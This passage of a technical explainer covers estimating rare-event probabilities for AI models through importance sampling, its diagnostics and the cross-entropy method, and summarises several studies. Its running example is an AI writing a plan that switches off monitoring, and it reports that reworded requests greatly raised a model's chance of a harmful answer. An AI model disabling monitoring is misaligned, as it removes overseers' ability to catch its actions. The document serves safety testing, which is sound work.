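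People don't meet the requirement. If an engineer writes a plan that switches off the monitoring, no one can say how probable it was that she would write that exact plan. H(a) is therefore unknown for every sample, and so is the weight. Using M(a) in its place would be circular, because we are trying to check whether M matches H. We can change which situations people face and reweight the results, because those weights depend only on how often each situation arises, but we can't reweight the actions people choose within a situation. Importance sampling over actions can therefore estimate M(B), but we have to estimate H(B) by counting how often people's actions fall in B.

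### Tests on language models

Research on rare outputs of language models largely starts from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center. They fed three small models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The task was to estimate how often the model would choose a particular token.

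Wu and Hilton picked up to 256 target tokens for each kind of input, with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then gave each method about 65,000 runs, so few that plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

They tried two forms of importance sampling, both of which favour inputs that make the target token likelier. They also tried methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity without finding any input that triggers the target. On the four-layer model, the better form of importance sampling had a typical error of a factor of about 5. The better extrapolation method had a typical error of about 9, and guessing the same best constant for every token gave about 14. (These factors come from the root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale.)

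The methods would perform worse in real use than these figures indicate. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which a logarithmic score can't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that someone estimating an unknown probability would not have true values to fit. Using the same models and inputs, they found that importance sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero because the proposal had not generated any input that produced the token.

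Reweighting can't help if the search finds no examples of the rare event. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. The hash is designed so that finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. An imitator might likewise have failures that occur only after an obscure beginning that no proposal generates.

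Angell and colleagues studied a problem closer to ours, in which the input is fixed and the output varies. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

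To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used a copy of each model, altered to make harmful answers more likely, as the proposal. They used a tenth of the requests to choose one version of the copy, then drew 1,000 answers to every request and reweighted them. The results generally agreed with plain estimates from 10,000 answers. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

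Comparison with plain sampling is the weakest check for the rarest events, where importance sampling is most useful. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the plain sample is expected to contain only one case, which is too few to check the importance sampling estimate. For one request to the model Phi-4, importance sampling gave an estimate of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

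Another language model classified the answers as harmful or harmless, so its mistakes affect the estimate. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 will appear about eleven times as common as it is, however good the weights are. Any suspect event that takes judgement to recognize has this problem, so someone should check the flagged samples with the largest weights.

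Yang and colleagues dealt with the lack of reliable true values by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate another way. In most of their 319 events, a chosen token appears somewhere in a short continuation of a prompt. For example, "Sorceress" appears within 50 tokens of "Once upon a time" with a probability of about 1 in 16,000. To calculate these probabilities, they could let the model write normally and add up the probability it gave the token at each step until the token appeared. On average, this sum exactly equals the event's probability, and every text contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. The resulting reference values had relative errors of roughly 1% for the rarest events.

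Their method, Iterative Unalignment, also uses an altered copy of the model as the proposal, but trains a new copy for each event. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and on a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. Because a few extreme weights can dominate an average error, they instead measured how many samples it took for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The table gives typical numbers for single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

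| Model and length of text | Plain sampling | Importance sampling, after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 |

Even including the computation used to train the proposal, the method needed about 950 times less computation than plain sampling for the 50-token texts. It was less successful with events that combined several tokens. When three given words had to appear in any order, it needed at best 196 times fewer samples, and training offset most of that saving. Yang and colleagues think the difficulty is covering every order in which the words can appear. A plan to switch off monitoring can take many more forms, so their single-token results probably overstate how well the method would estimate the probability of such a plan.

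Other researchers avoid building a proposal model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explores unusual texts through a chain of small changes to existing ones. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own events, it found no examples of the ones rarer than about 1 in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and keeps shifting effort towards the unfinished texts that look most promising. This method is related to splitting.

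### When plain sampling from the imitator is enough

Importance sampling may not be worth the trouble for the server example. M(B) is 1 in 10,000 there, so a million samples from M would measure it to within 10%. Sampling a million long plans is a large job, but an ordinary one by machine learning standards, and a rougher estimate would need far fewer samples.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest how rare an event must be before importance sampling takes less computation than plain sampling. One of their events, three words appearing in a given order, also had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling needed 256 samples to get within a factor of ten, where plain sampling needed 29,000, but with training included it took more than twice as much computation. It took slightly less than plain sampling at 1 in 33,000, and 35 times less at 1 in 800,000. For someone who wanted a more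 precise answer, importance sampling would start saving computation at less rare events, because training takes the same amount of computation while plain sampling takes more.

Much rarer events matter when a developer wants to show that M(B) is small enough to be harmless whatever people do. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 must do B in fewer than 1 in 10 million decisions, M(B) has to be below 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this with plain sampling would take 3 billion samples without a single case of B. Importance sampling could take a few thousand samples, and a tenfold error would be tolerable if the estimate were 1 in a trillion. The developer would have to trust that the proposal had not missed a common route to B, because that would make the estimate too low and understate the risk.

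Importance sampling also helps when a tester needs to know M(B) separately for many contexts. The average over contexts is no harder to estimate than M(B) for a single context, because the tester can draw a new context for each sample. But finding the contexts where B is most likely takes a separate estimate for each. Angell and colleagues found that these probabilities can differ enormously even between wordings of the same request. They had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

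At a million samples each, 10,000 contexts would take 10 billion plain samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and a similar saving here would reduce the total to between 500 million and a billion. They also used a single proposal for all their requests, which shared the work of finding it across them. The number of samples to judge would fall by the same factor, and if recognizing B takes an expert's time, judging may well cost more than generating the plans.

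## Why can importance weights make an estimate useless?

An importance sampling estimate is right on average across many runs, but a tester usually runs it only once. If most of that average comes from enormous weights that appear in one run out of a thousand, the other 999 runs will give estimates that are much too low, often with no sign of a problem in the data.

### How small changes add up over a long text

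Under the proposal g, the importance weights w(a) average exactly 1. Their variance is

Var(w) = (sum over all a of M(a)²/g(a)) − 1 = χ²(M‖g),

the chi-squared divergence between target and proposal. For a rare event B, the relevant target is M restricted to B, written M(·|B), and the relative error of an estimate from n samples is the square root of χ²(M(·|B)‖g)/n.

These two divergences can be very different for the same proposal, so a proposal that works well for one event may be useless for another. In the ten-step example, with boldness raised to 0.8, χ² is about 2.2 for the event "eight or more bold steps", which is why a thousand runs were enough. Over all runs, χ² is 1.2 million, because the ordinary agent takes ten cautious steps in 35% of runs, while the proposal does so once in 10 million runs, and each such run has a weight of 3.4 million.

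Length makes the problem worse. If the steps are independent, the mean square of the weight (which is 1 + χ²) is the product of the mean squares for the individual steps. This also holds for text if each token contributes the same factor whatever came before it. Suppose the factor is 1.05 per token, as when a fair coin is changed to one that lands heads 61% of the time. Over 200 tokens, the mean square grows to 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so a relative error of 10% takes 1.7 million samples. Over 2,000 tokens, it grows to about 10⁴².

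A token contributes a factor of 1 if g leaves its probabilities unchanged. If g changes the probabilities of only five of the 200 tokens, the product is 1.28. The problem arises with proposals that change every token's probabilities slightly, as a retrained copy of a model tends to do.

### Precise-looking estimates that are far too low

The variance can also be infinite. Suppose the target is an exponential waiting time with a mean of one hour, and the proposal is exponential with a mean of 20 minutes. A wait of x hours then has a weight of e^(2x)/3, which grows so fast that the sum of M²/g is infinite. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017) simulated this case 100 times in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, and the plain estimates still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

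A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so the variance is finite as long as g can produce all of them. But a finite variance helps little when the largest possible weight is enormous. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the same paper, reports an experiment with 10,000 draws from a proposal with wider tails than the target, which guarantees a limit on the weights. With 128 variables, only a few draws had weights noticeably above zero. With 1,024 variables, the limit was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and no weight in the sample came close to it.

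*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example with coins. The proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the target's total probability, which is 1. A run with 50 heads has a weight of 0.00016, and a run with 70 heads has a weight of about 3,700. The target typically gives about 70 heads, but a fair coin gives 70 or more only once in 25,000 runs.

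The next table, worked out from the binomial distribution, shows what usually happens.

| Runs drawn | What the batch usually lacks | How often it lacks them | Average estimate when it does (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | runs with more than 66 heads | 65% | 0.22 |
| 3,700 | runs with more than 68 heads | 71% | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | runs with more than 74 heads | 75% | 0.84 |

In the first row, the standard error computed from the sample would be around 0.1, so a tester would report 0.22 give or take 0.1 and rule out the true value. The actual standard error is about 53. It is so large because a very rare batch gives an estimate that is far too high. For example, a single run with 75 heads would push the estimate from 1,000 draws to about 260. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran this example with up to a million draws, and the estimated error stayed fairly small throughout.

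The sample cannot reveal the true variance, because if n weights average 1, their mean square cannot exceed n, and here the true mean square is 2.8 million. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proves a general version. With fewer than about χ² samples, there is at least an even chance that either the average weight is clearly too high or the estimated mean square is wrong. A common practice is to sample until the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule will probably stop at or before a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however badly the proposal fits. Their bound on that size is far too large to be practical, but the proof shows that the rule is unsound in principle.

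### How many samples are enough?

Variance can also make an estimate look worse than it is, because it is sensitive to outcomes that hardly affect the answer. In the coin example, the variance comes mainly from runs with around 84 heads, but the target produces 84 or more heads only once in a thousand runs. An estimate that missed all of those runs would be off by 0.1%.

Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore use the KL divergence from target to proposal, which is the average of log w over draws from the target. They prove that about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that log w stays close to its average. To estimate the probability of a rare event B with a small relative error, we use the divergence from M(·|B) to g. For plain sampling, where g = M, this gives a sample size of 1/M(B), the number of draws in which we expect to see the event once.

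The KL criterion never requires more samples than the chi-squared one, because KL is at most log(1 + χ²). In the coin example, it gives 3,700 samples instead of 2.8 million. It gives about 130 instead of 17,000 for the 200-token text if every token is a fair coin that g changes to 61% heads.

These figures are only rough guides. In the second row of the table, 3,700 runs usually give an estimate far below 1 because log w varies too much around its average. Its standard deviation under the target is 3.9, a factor of nearly 50 in the weight, so going one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 80 to 180,000 samples.

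Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) close this gap with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As the problem gets harder, the estimate converges to the true probability if and only if n becomes large compared with the ratio M(a|B)/g(a) for nearly all actions a drawn from M(·|B). The KL divergence can mislead because it is an average, which a few extreme ratios can raise even when they hardly affect the estimate. When log w has a wide spread with no upper limit, exp(KL) samples are too few, and n must exceed that number by more than the spread. In the coin example this means well over 180,000 runs, which agrees with the table.

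Beh and colleagues also prove that a proposal can produce an ever-growing number of samples in B and still give a wrong estimate.

Beh and colleagues then study a common test case for new methods, in which normally distributed variables cross a distant threshold. If g is the normal distribution closest to M(·|B) by KL divergence, the number of samples needed hardly depends on how rare the event is, whereas plain sampling needs many more than 1/M(B). But the weights under this g still have a very heavy tail. They conjecture that once there are enough samples for both methods to work, plain sampling may converge faster. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on a system driven by random noise. One method used an automatically tuned proposal, and its measured error was occasionally so large that they had to plot the median of 20 repetitions.

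### What the standard checks detect

Testers rarely know either divergence, so they look for warning signs in the weights they have drawn. The most common check is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and falls to 1 when a single weight makes up nearly all of the total. On average it should be about n/(1 + χ²), so a million of the 200-token texts would be equivalent to about 58 equally weighted ones. This check works well on the coin example. In the first row of the table, the effective sample size would be about 4 out of 1,000, a clear sign that the reported standard error is unreliable.

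However, the formula does not depend on the event B. If we sample directly from M, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n, even if no sample falls in B. A tester who wants to estimate M(B) should therefore apply the formula only to the samples in B, and also count those samples.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest sampling until the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated batches, falls below about 1%. This check also detects the problem in the coin example, but they give a case where it fails. There, g chooses uniformly from a million numbered boxes, while the target chooses the last box just over half the time and otherwise chooses uniformly among the rest. Unless a batch includes the last box, every weight is exactly 1/2. With 1,000 draws, 99.9% of batches would miss that box and have equal weights, even though it has over half the target's probability.

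The only remaining sign of the problem in that case is that the weights average 1/2 instead of 1. Many testers miss it because they self-normalise the weights, dividing them by their sum instead of by n. Self-normalising is necessary when the target's probabilities are known only up to a constant factor, as is common in Bayesian statistics. It introduces a small bias that disappears as n grows.

Language models give exact probabilities, so self-normalising is unnecessary, and for rare events it can make the estimate much worse. In the ten-step example, the ordinary agent takes two or fewer bold steps in 93% of runs, but 92% of batches of 1,000 runs from the bold proposal contain no such run. In those batches, the weights add up on average to only 7% of what they should. Self-normalising divides by that sum, which makes the estimate of M(B) about fourteen times too high. Without that division,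 the estimate from the same runs is accurate to about 5%.

Pareto smoothing adjusts the weights and also gives a warning when the estimate may be unreliable. Vehtari and colleagues take the largest weights (about 95 out of 1,000, or 300 out of 10,000) and fit them with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard family of curves for the upper tail of a distribution. They then replace these weights with typical values from the fitted curve, capped at the largest original weight. This reduces the jumps in the estimate but adds some bias.

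The shape of the curve, k, measures how heavy the tail is. The variance is finite when k is below 0.5 and infinite when it is above. Vehtari and colleagues estimate that a reliable result takes about 10^(1/(1−k)) samples:

- 100 when k is 0.5
- about 2,200 when k is 0.7
- 100,000 when k is 0.8
- 10 billion when k is 0.9.

They advise against trusting an estimate when k is above the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), which is 0.67 for 1,000 samples. Above 0.7, bias makes up most of the error and the reported standard error becomes unreliable. In the waiting-time example k is 2/3, so smoothing can still help even though the variance is infinite.

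The k value is a better guide than whether the variance is finite, because it describes how the weights behave at the actual sample size. In the experiment with many variables, it rose above 0.7 as the estimates deteriorated, even though the weights had an upper limit. But it extrapolates from the weights in the sample. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that in a case like the numbered boxes the tail could look thin when it isn't, and report that they have not seen this in their own applications except with very small samples. Most of those applications involve smooth distributions, where moderately large weights give some indication of larger ones. Text is less smooth, because a model can reach the same outcome through two passages that share almost no words.

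### A route the proposal never takes

Suppose a maintenance plan can switch off the monitoring either by stopping the monitoring service with a command or by editing a settings file so that alerts go nowhere. M(B) is still 1 in 10,000, and suppose nine tenths of that comes from edits to the settings file. The tester builds a proposal from examples of the command. Half of the proposal's plans stop the service, with the same relative probabilities as under M, and the other half are ordinary maintenance. The proposal edits the settings file in this way only once in a billion plans.

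From 1,000 samples, the tester would estimate M(B) at 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. Every check would look good:

| Check | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Samples in B | about 500 |
| Relative standard error | 3% |
| Effective sample size within B | about 500 |
| Largest weight's share within B | 0.2% |
| Pareto k within B | no warning, because the weights are equal |
| Average of all the weights | 1, give or take 0.03 |

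We could detect the problem with the numbered boxes from the average weight, but we can't here, because the missing plans lower that average by only 0.00009, far less than its random variation.

The estimator is still unbiased. About one batch in a million would include an edit to the settings file, with a weight of 90,000, and the tester would then estimate the probability of B at 90, which is impossible. Averaging this estimate with those from all the other batches gives exactly 1 in 10,000. Drawing a fixed share of the samples from M would prevent such extreme weights, but the tester would still need enough of those samples to find the second route.

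### What happened with code-writing models

The same problem occurred in an experiment with real models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to write more secure code, then estimated how often the models still failed. They built the proposal by reversing the change that this training had made to the token probabilities and going further in that direction until failures were common.

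They made two estimates from one batch of 1,024 answers. One was the usual importance sampling estimate. The other extrapolated the failure rate, using the token probabilities of the sampled failures to calculate how fast the rate was changing. This extrapolation relies on the logarithm of the failure rate following a nearly straight line back to the original model. For comparison, they also reweighted answers from a second proposal, which they chose using a pilot sample of labelled answers.

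Reweighting worked well on 29 targets involving short expressions, where each failure takes a single form. The typical error was a factor of 1.35 with the first proposal and 1.19 with the second. Another 12 targets involved whole functions, which can fail in several ways. For these, the researchers measured coverage, the share of failures in a large direct sample whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures. The table gives each estimate divided by the directly counted rate for seven of the 12 targets.

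| Coverage | Failures counted directly | Reweighted, first proposal | Reweighted, second proposal | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 5 | 11 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| 61% | 23 | 4.56 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 20 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 5.03 |
| 97% | 29 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 37 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.21 |

In the first row, both reweighted estimates are more than 60 times too low. The 95% interval for the first runs from 0.008 to 0.02, so it doesn't come close to the correct value of 1. Reichherzer and colleagues computed these intervals by resampling the batch, and point out that they cannot allow for kinds of failure that the batch lacks. The 11 in the second row is the opposite error, which occurs when a rare kind of failure happens to turn up once with a huge weight. Its interval runs from 0.19 to 52, so at least it signals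 that something is wrong. (With only five failures counted directly, the reference rate is itself uncertain.)

The second and third rows come from a task to convert a file from one format to another. The secure solution uses a safe loading function. Every failing program in the direct counts already used that function, but failed the security test because it didn't handle the error that a malicious file caused. Reversing the security training presumably brought back the unsafe function instead, which would explain why the amplified failures looked so different from those in the direct counts.

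A single missing sequence can ruin an estimate. In a separate test on 35 of the short-expression targets, the researchers amplified the failures more strongly. The typical error stayed at a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a slightly weaker setting, one sequence had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that target, and the new batch didn't contain it.

Extrapolation avoided the worst errors and came within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 targets. All these results are for one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. A tester could compute both estimates and treat a large disagreement as a warning. This would have worked in the first two rows of the table, but less well in the third, where the first reweighted estimate and the extrapolated one are within a factor of three of each other but are 24 and 8 times too low, respectively. Both estimates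 depend on the same amplified failures, and Reichherzer and colleagues could see the error only because they had also drawn 100,000 answers directly.

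## How does the cross-entropy method find where the rare event happens?

A good proposal was easy to guess in the ten-step example. Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method in the late 1990s for events where nobody can guess one. The method adjusts the proposal in stages, each time using the samples that came closest to the event, until the event becomes common under the proposal.

### Sample, select and refit

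The method needs a score that rises as an action gets closer to the event, and a family of proposals with adjustable settings. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, set out the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of samples from the current proposal, starting with the original distribution M.
2. Rank the samples by score and set a threshold that the best fraction ρ of them reach, usually between 1% and 10%. If this threshold lies beyond the score that defines the event, use the event's own score.
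3. Give each survivor its importance weight and refit the proposal to the weighted survivors.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the threshold reaches the event.
5. Draw a fresh and usually larger sample from the last proposal, and estimate M(B) by importance sampling.

The refitting rule in step 3 comes from the ideal proposal g*, which is M restricted to B. We can't use g* itself, but we can look for the member g_v of our family that is closest to it in KL divergence, where v stands for the adjustable settings:

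KL(g*‖g_v) = sum over a in B of g*(a)·log g*(a) − sum over a in B of g*(a)·log g_v(a).

Only the last sum depends on v, so the best v makes that sum as large as possible. Since g*(a) = M(a)/M(B), the unknown M(B) only divides the sum by a constant, which doesn't change the best v. We therefore choose v to maximize

sum over a in B of M(a)·log g_v(a).

To estimate this sum from samples of the current proposal g, we weight each sample by w(a) = M(a)/g(a) and maximize

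sum over the samples in B of w(a)·log g_v(a).

This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting with each sample counted w(a) times. For a language model, it means training a copy on the surviving texts with log loss, with each text's loss weighted by w(a). In the early rounds, the event "reaches the current threshold" replaces B.

De Boer and colleagues prefer to minimize KL divergence rather than the variance of the final estimate, because the v that does so often has an exact formula. Minimizing the variance generally takes complicated numerical work.

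In the ten-step example, v is the chance of a bold step, and the best v is the weighted share of bold steps among the survivors. The table shows the search with ρ = 10%, calculated exactly, as if each batch were very large.

| Round | Bold probability used | Threshold (bold steps) | Share of runs that survive | Ordinary agent's chance of reaching the threshold | Refitted bold probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
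| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 26% | 1 in 4 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 4 | 18% | 1 in 78 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 6 | 19% | 1 in 6,800 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 8 | 18% | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.80 |

More than 10% survive because many runs tie at the threshold. With 1,000 runs in each round and 1,000 more for the final estimate, the relative error would be about 4.6%, the same as with the guessed proposal. The weights stop further rounds from pushing the bold probability towards 1, which would make the estimate worse.

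De Boer and colleagues give the example of a network with five links of random length, where the rare event is that the shortest path across it is longer than 2. The method adjusts five settings, the average lengths of the links. Five rounds of 1,000 samples raised the average for the first link from 0.25 to 1.69 but left the third almost unchanged, and these results also showed which links matter. A final sample of 100,000 gave an estimated probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling took 100 million samples and about 2,000 times as much computing time to reach the same precision.

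### How the search can miss half the event

Suppose the agent takes twenty steps, and B happens if at least eight of the first ten are bold (the early route) or at least eight of the last ten are (the late route). The routes are equally likely, so M(B) is 7.47 in 10 million. The tester wrote the score with the early route in mind, so it counts bold steps among the first ten. A run that completes the late route also gets the full score of 8, but a run that nearly completes it gets no credit for coming close.

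If the proposal has one bold probability for each half, the first climbs from 0.1 to 0.8 as before. The other stays near 0.1, because bold steps in the second half add nothing to a run's score until there are eight of them. The chance that any of the 5,000 runs takes the late route is about 1 in 500. The tester would almost certainly report a probability of about 3.74 in 10 million, with a standard error of 4.6%. This estimate would miss half the true value, and the tester couldn't detect the error from the weights.

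A better score, such as the number of bold steps in whichever half has more, would not be enough if the proposal still chose each step independently. The best such proposal by KL divergence makes every step bold with probability 0.45. But runs that reach B usually have one bold half and one ordinary half, and a proposal with independent steps cannot randomly select one half to make bold. Only 5.5% of its runs would reach B, and the relative error from 1,000 runs would be about 108%. A mixture in which the bold half is chosen by a coin flip would bring the error back to 4.6%.

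Mixtures have many more settings to fit, though, and can still lose one of the ways the event happens. In *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models*, Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2023) used a five-part network that fails if parts 1 and 2 both break, if part 3 breaks, or if parts 4 and 5 both break. The network fails 2.8 times in 1,000, which is not very rare. They ran a standard version of the method 500 times, with a three-part mixture and 1,000 samples per round. The estimates fell into three clusters, depending on whether the final proposal had lost none, one or two of the three ways to fail.

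Part 3 breaks only once in 1,000 samples, so 37% of first batches contain no example of it. Refitting then sets its probability to zero, where it stays in every later round, and the estimate misses over a third of the true value. Chan and colleagues prevented this by adding a small amount of made-up data at each refit, which keeps every probability above zero. Most runs then found all three ways to fail, and the average estimate was within 0.5% of the truth. De Boer and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of moving only part of the way from the old settings to the new ones in each round.

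Engineers have seen the same problem in other tests. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), a cross-entropy variant found only two of a system's four ways to fail. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a search that missed one of three failure regions because the proposal seldom produced extreme values, and reports that a proposal with heavier tails did better.

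In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) compare such methods to a greedy search, which moves towards whatever scores highest now and may leave the most important region behind. They instead run many short searches and keep each one out of regions that earlier searches explored. To tell whether two samples belong to different regions, they check whether the score dips at their midpoint. This check works for lists of numbers, but two server plans have no obvious midpoint. A tester working with text could still run several searches from different starting examples and compare the routes they find.

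### Too few survivors

Each refit uses only the surviving samples, so it can be inaccurate when there are too few of them for the number of settings. In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn tried a longer version of the ten-step problem, with 80 steps and an event that requires at least 48 bold steps. The true probability of this event is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. They gave each step its own probability and kept about the best 1% of 10,000 samples in each round, which left only 100 to 200 or so survivors to determine 80 settings. The final estimate from 50,000 samples was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a reported relative error of 30%, which put it more than five reported standard errors from the true value.

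The family of proposals was adequate. When Kroese and colleagues fitted the same 80 settings to 10,000 samples drawn almost directly from the ideal proposal, the estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸, with a relative error of 1%. They obtained those samples by starting from a run in which the event occurred and changing one step at a time so that it still occurred. They also report that larger tuning batches would have improved the original search considerably, but that the problem gets worse as the number of steps grows.

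If the score only records whether the event happened, there may be no samples to keep. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that the estimate is then zero and the search may never find a good proposal. Switching off the monitoring is a yes-or-no event, so a tester would need a graded score, such as the probability a classifier gives that a plan interferes with alerts. The search could then also miss interfering plans that the classifier scores too low.

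### Why the final sample should be fresh

Reusing the tuning samples to save effort biases the final estimate if they are weighted as if they had come from the refitted proposal. With the runs from round 4 of the ten-step search, the estimate would average 1.55 in 10 million, which is 58% too low. The refitted proposal gives those runs more probability than the proposal that produced them, so their weights are too small.

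The same runs give an unbiased estimate if we weight them using the proposal that generated them, which has a bold probability of 0.61. But we still shouldn't choose which round to report after seeing the results. Estimates that are too low often look precise, so picking the round with the smallest reported error would favour them. Drawing a fresh sample of a size fixed in advance avoids both problems.

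### Each round is a quantilizer

A quantilizer also keeps the top fraction of a batch. The weighted survivors of a round represent M restricted to scores above the threshold, which is a quantilizer with M as its base and q equal to M's chance of reaching the threshold. In the ten-step search, q falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 78, 1 in 6,800, and finally 1 in 2.7 million. By the last round, the quantilizer's guarantee only limits expected cost to 2.7 million times the imitator's, so a system that chose its actions this way would have almost no protection.

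Such strong selection is useful to a tester who only reads the plans and never carries them out. In the server example, we can select plans by the utility score itself and cut q by a factor of ten in each round. After four rounds q would be 1 in 10,000, so if each refit were accurate, every surviving plan would be to switch off the monitoring.

The search finds high-scoring actions that the imitator can produce, and it finds more of them where M wrongly gives such actions extra probability. It cannot distinguish these errors from rare but genuine human ideas, so the tester still has to compare the actions it finds with human demonstrations.

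Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) show in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when scores are noisy, keeping a top percentage of samples optimizes a quantile of the score instead of its average. Suppose one plan always scores 5, while another scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. If a batch runs each plan equally often, the top 10% consists entirely of the second plan's lucky runs, so the next proposal produces only that plan, despite its lower average.

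Goschin and colleagues offer a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the average. An earlier paper by Goschin, Littman and Ackley, *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, found the same contrast in evolutionary algorithms between keeping the top scorers and selecting in proportion to score. The usual version of CE may be better for finding suspect events if the quantilizer also scores each candidate once, because both will favor the same gambles.

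### A test on language models' arithmetic

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the cross-entropy method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to measure how often language models fail at school arithmetic. They turned nine word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each question several times and was counted as failing if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

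The failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. In one, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A search can exploit this pattern by asking about 2/7 more often. Kim and colleagues gave each changeable item its own set of probabilities and refitted them to the weighted failures over ten rounds. They then mixed in a fixed share of ordinary questions, between 10% and 50%, to keep the weights bounded.

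They measured the saving as the number of questions plain sampling needed, divided by the number their method needed, for equally narrow 99% confidence intervals. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on a problem about harvesting fruit. It depended heavily on the number of answers per vote:

| Answers per vote | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87% | 1.06 times |
| 8 | 0.13% | 2.75 times |
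| 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |

Voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently, which are easier for the search to target. But the factor of 156 is exceptional. Across 17 combinations of model and template, with the largest votes and 10% ordinary questions, the median saving was a factor of 4.6 and the second largest was 17. The method saved nothing where failures were common and spread out.

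The reported savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues counted tuning samples towards the final sample, and drawing an entirely new one could have cut the savings by up to half. They also reported only settings whose confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time in 100 repetitions. They could check this because they had already collected answers to every version of each question. Someone measuring an unknown rate could not use this check to rule out unreliable settings.

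The estimates separated models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On a problem about fish, with 16 answers per vote, gpt-oss failed 0.025% of the time, Gemini 0.033% and Qwen 0.061%. But "five nines" means at most one failure in 100,000, and none of the failure rates they could estimate was that low. Their search used only right-or-wrong scores. At a failure rate of 0.025%, a batch of 100,000 questions contains about 25 failures to learn from, but at five nines it would contain about one. For nine combinations of model and template, they found no failures, so the search had nothing to refit to and they could report only an upper bound of about 5 in a million.

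## How does splitting reach a rare event in stages?

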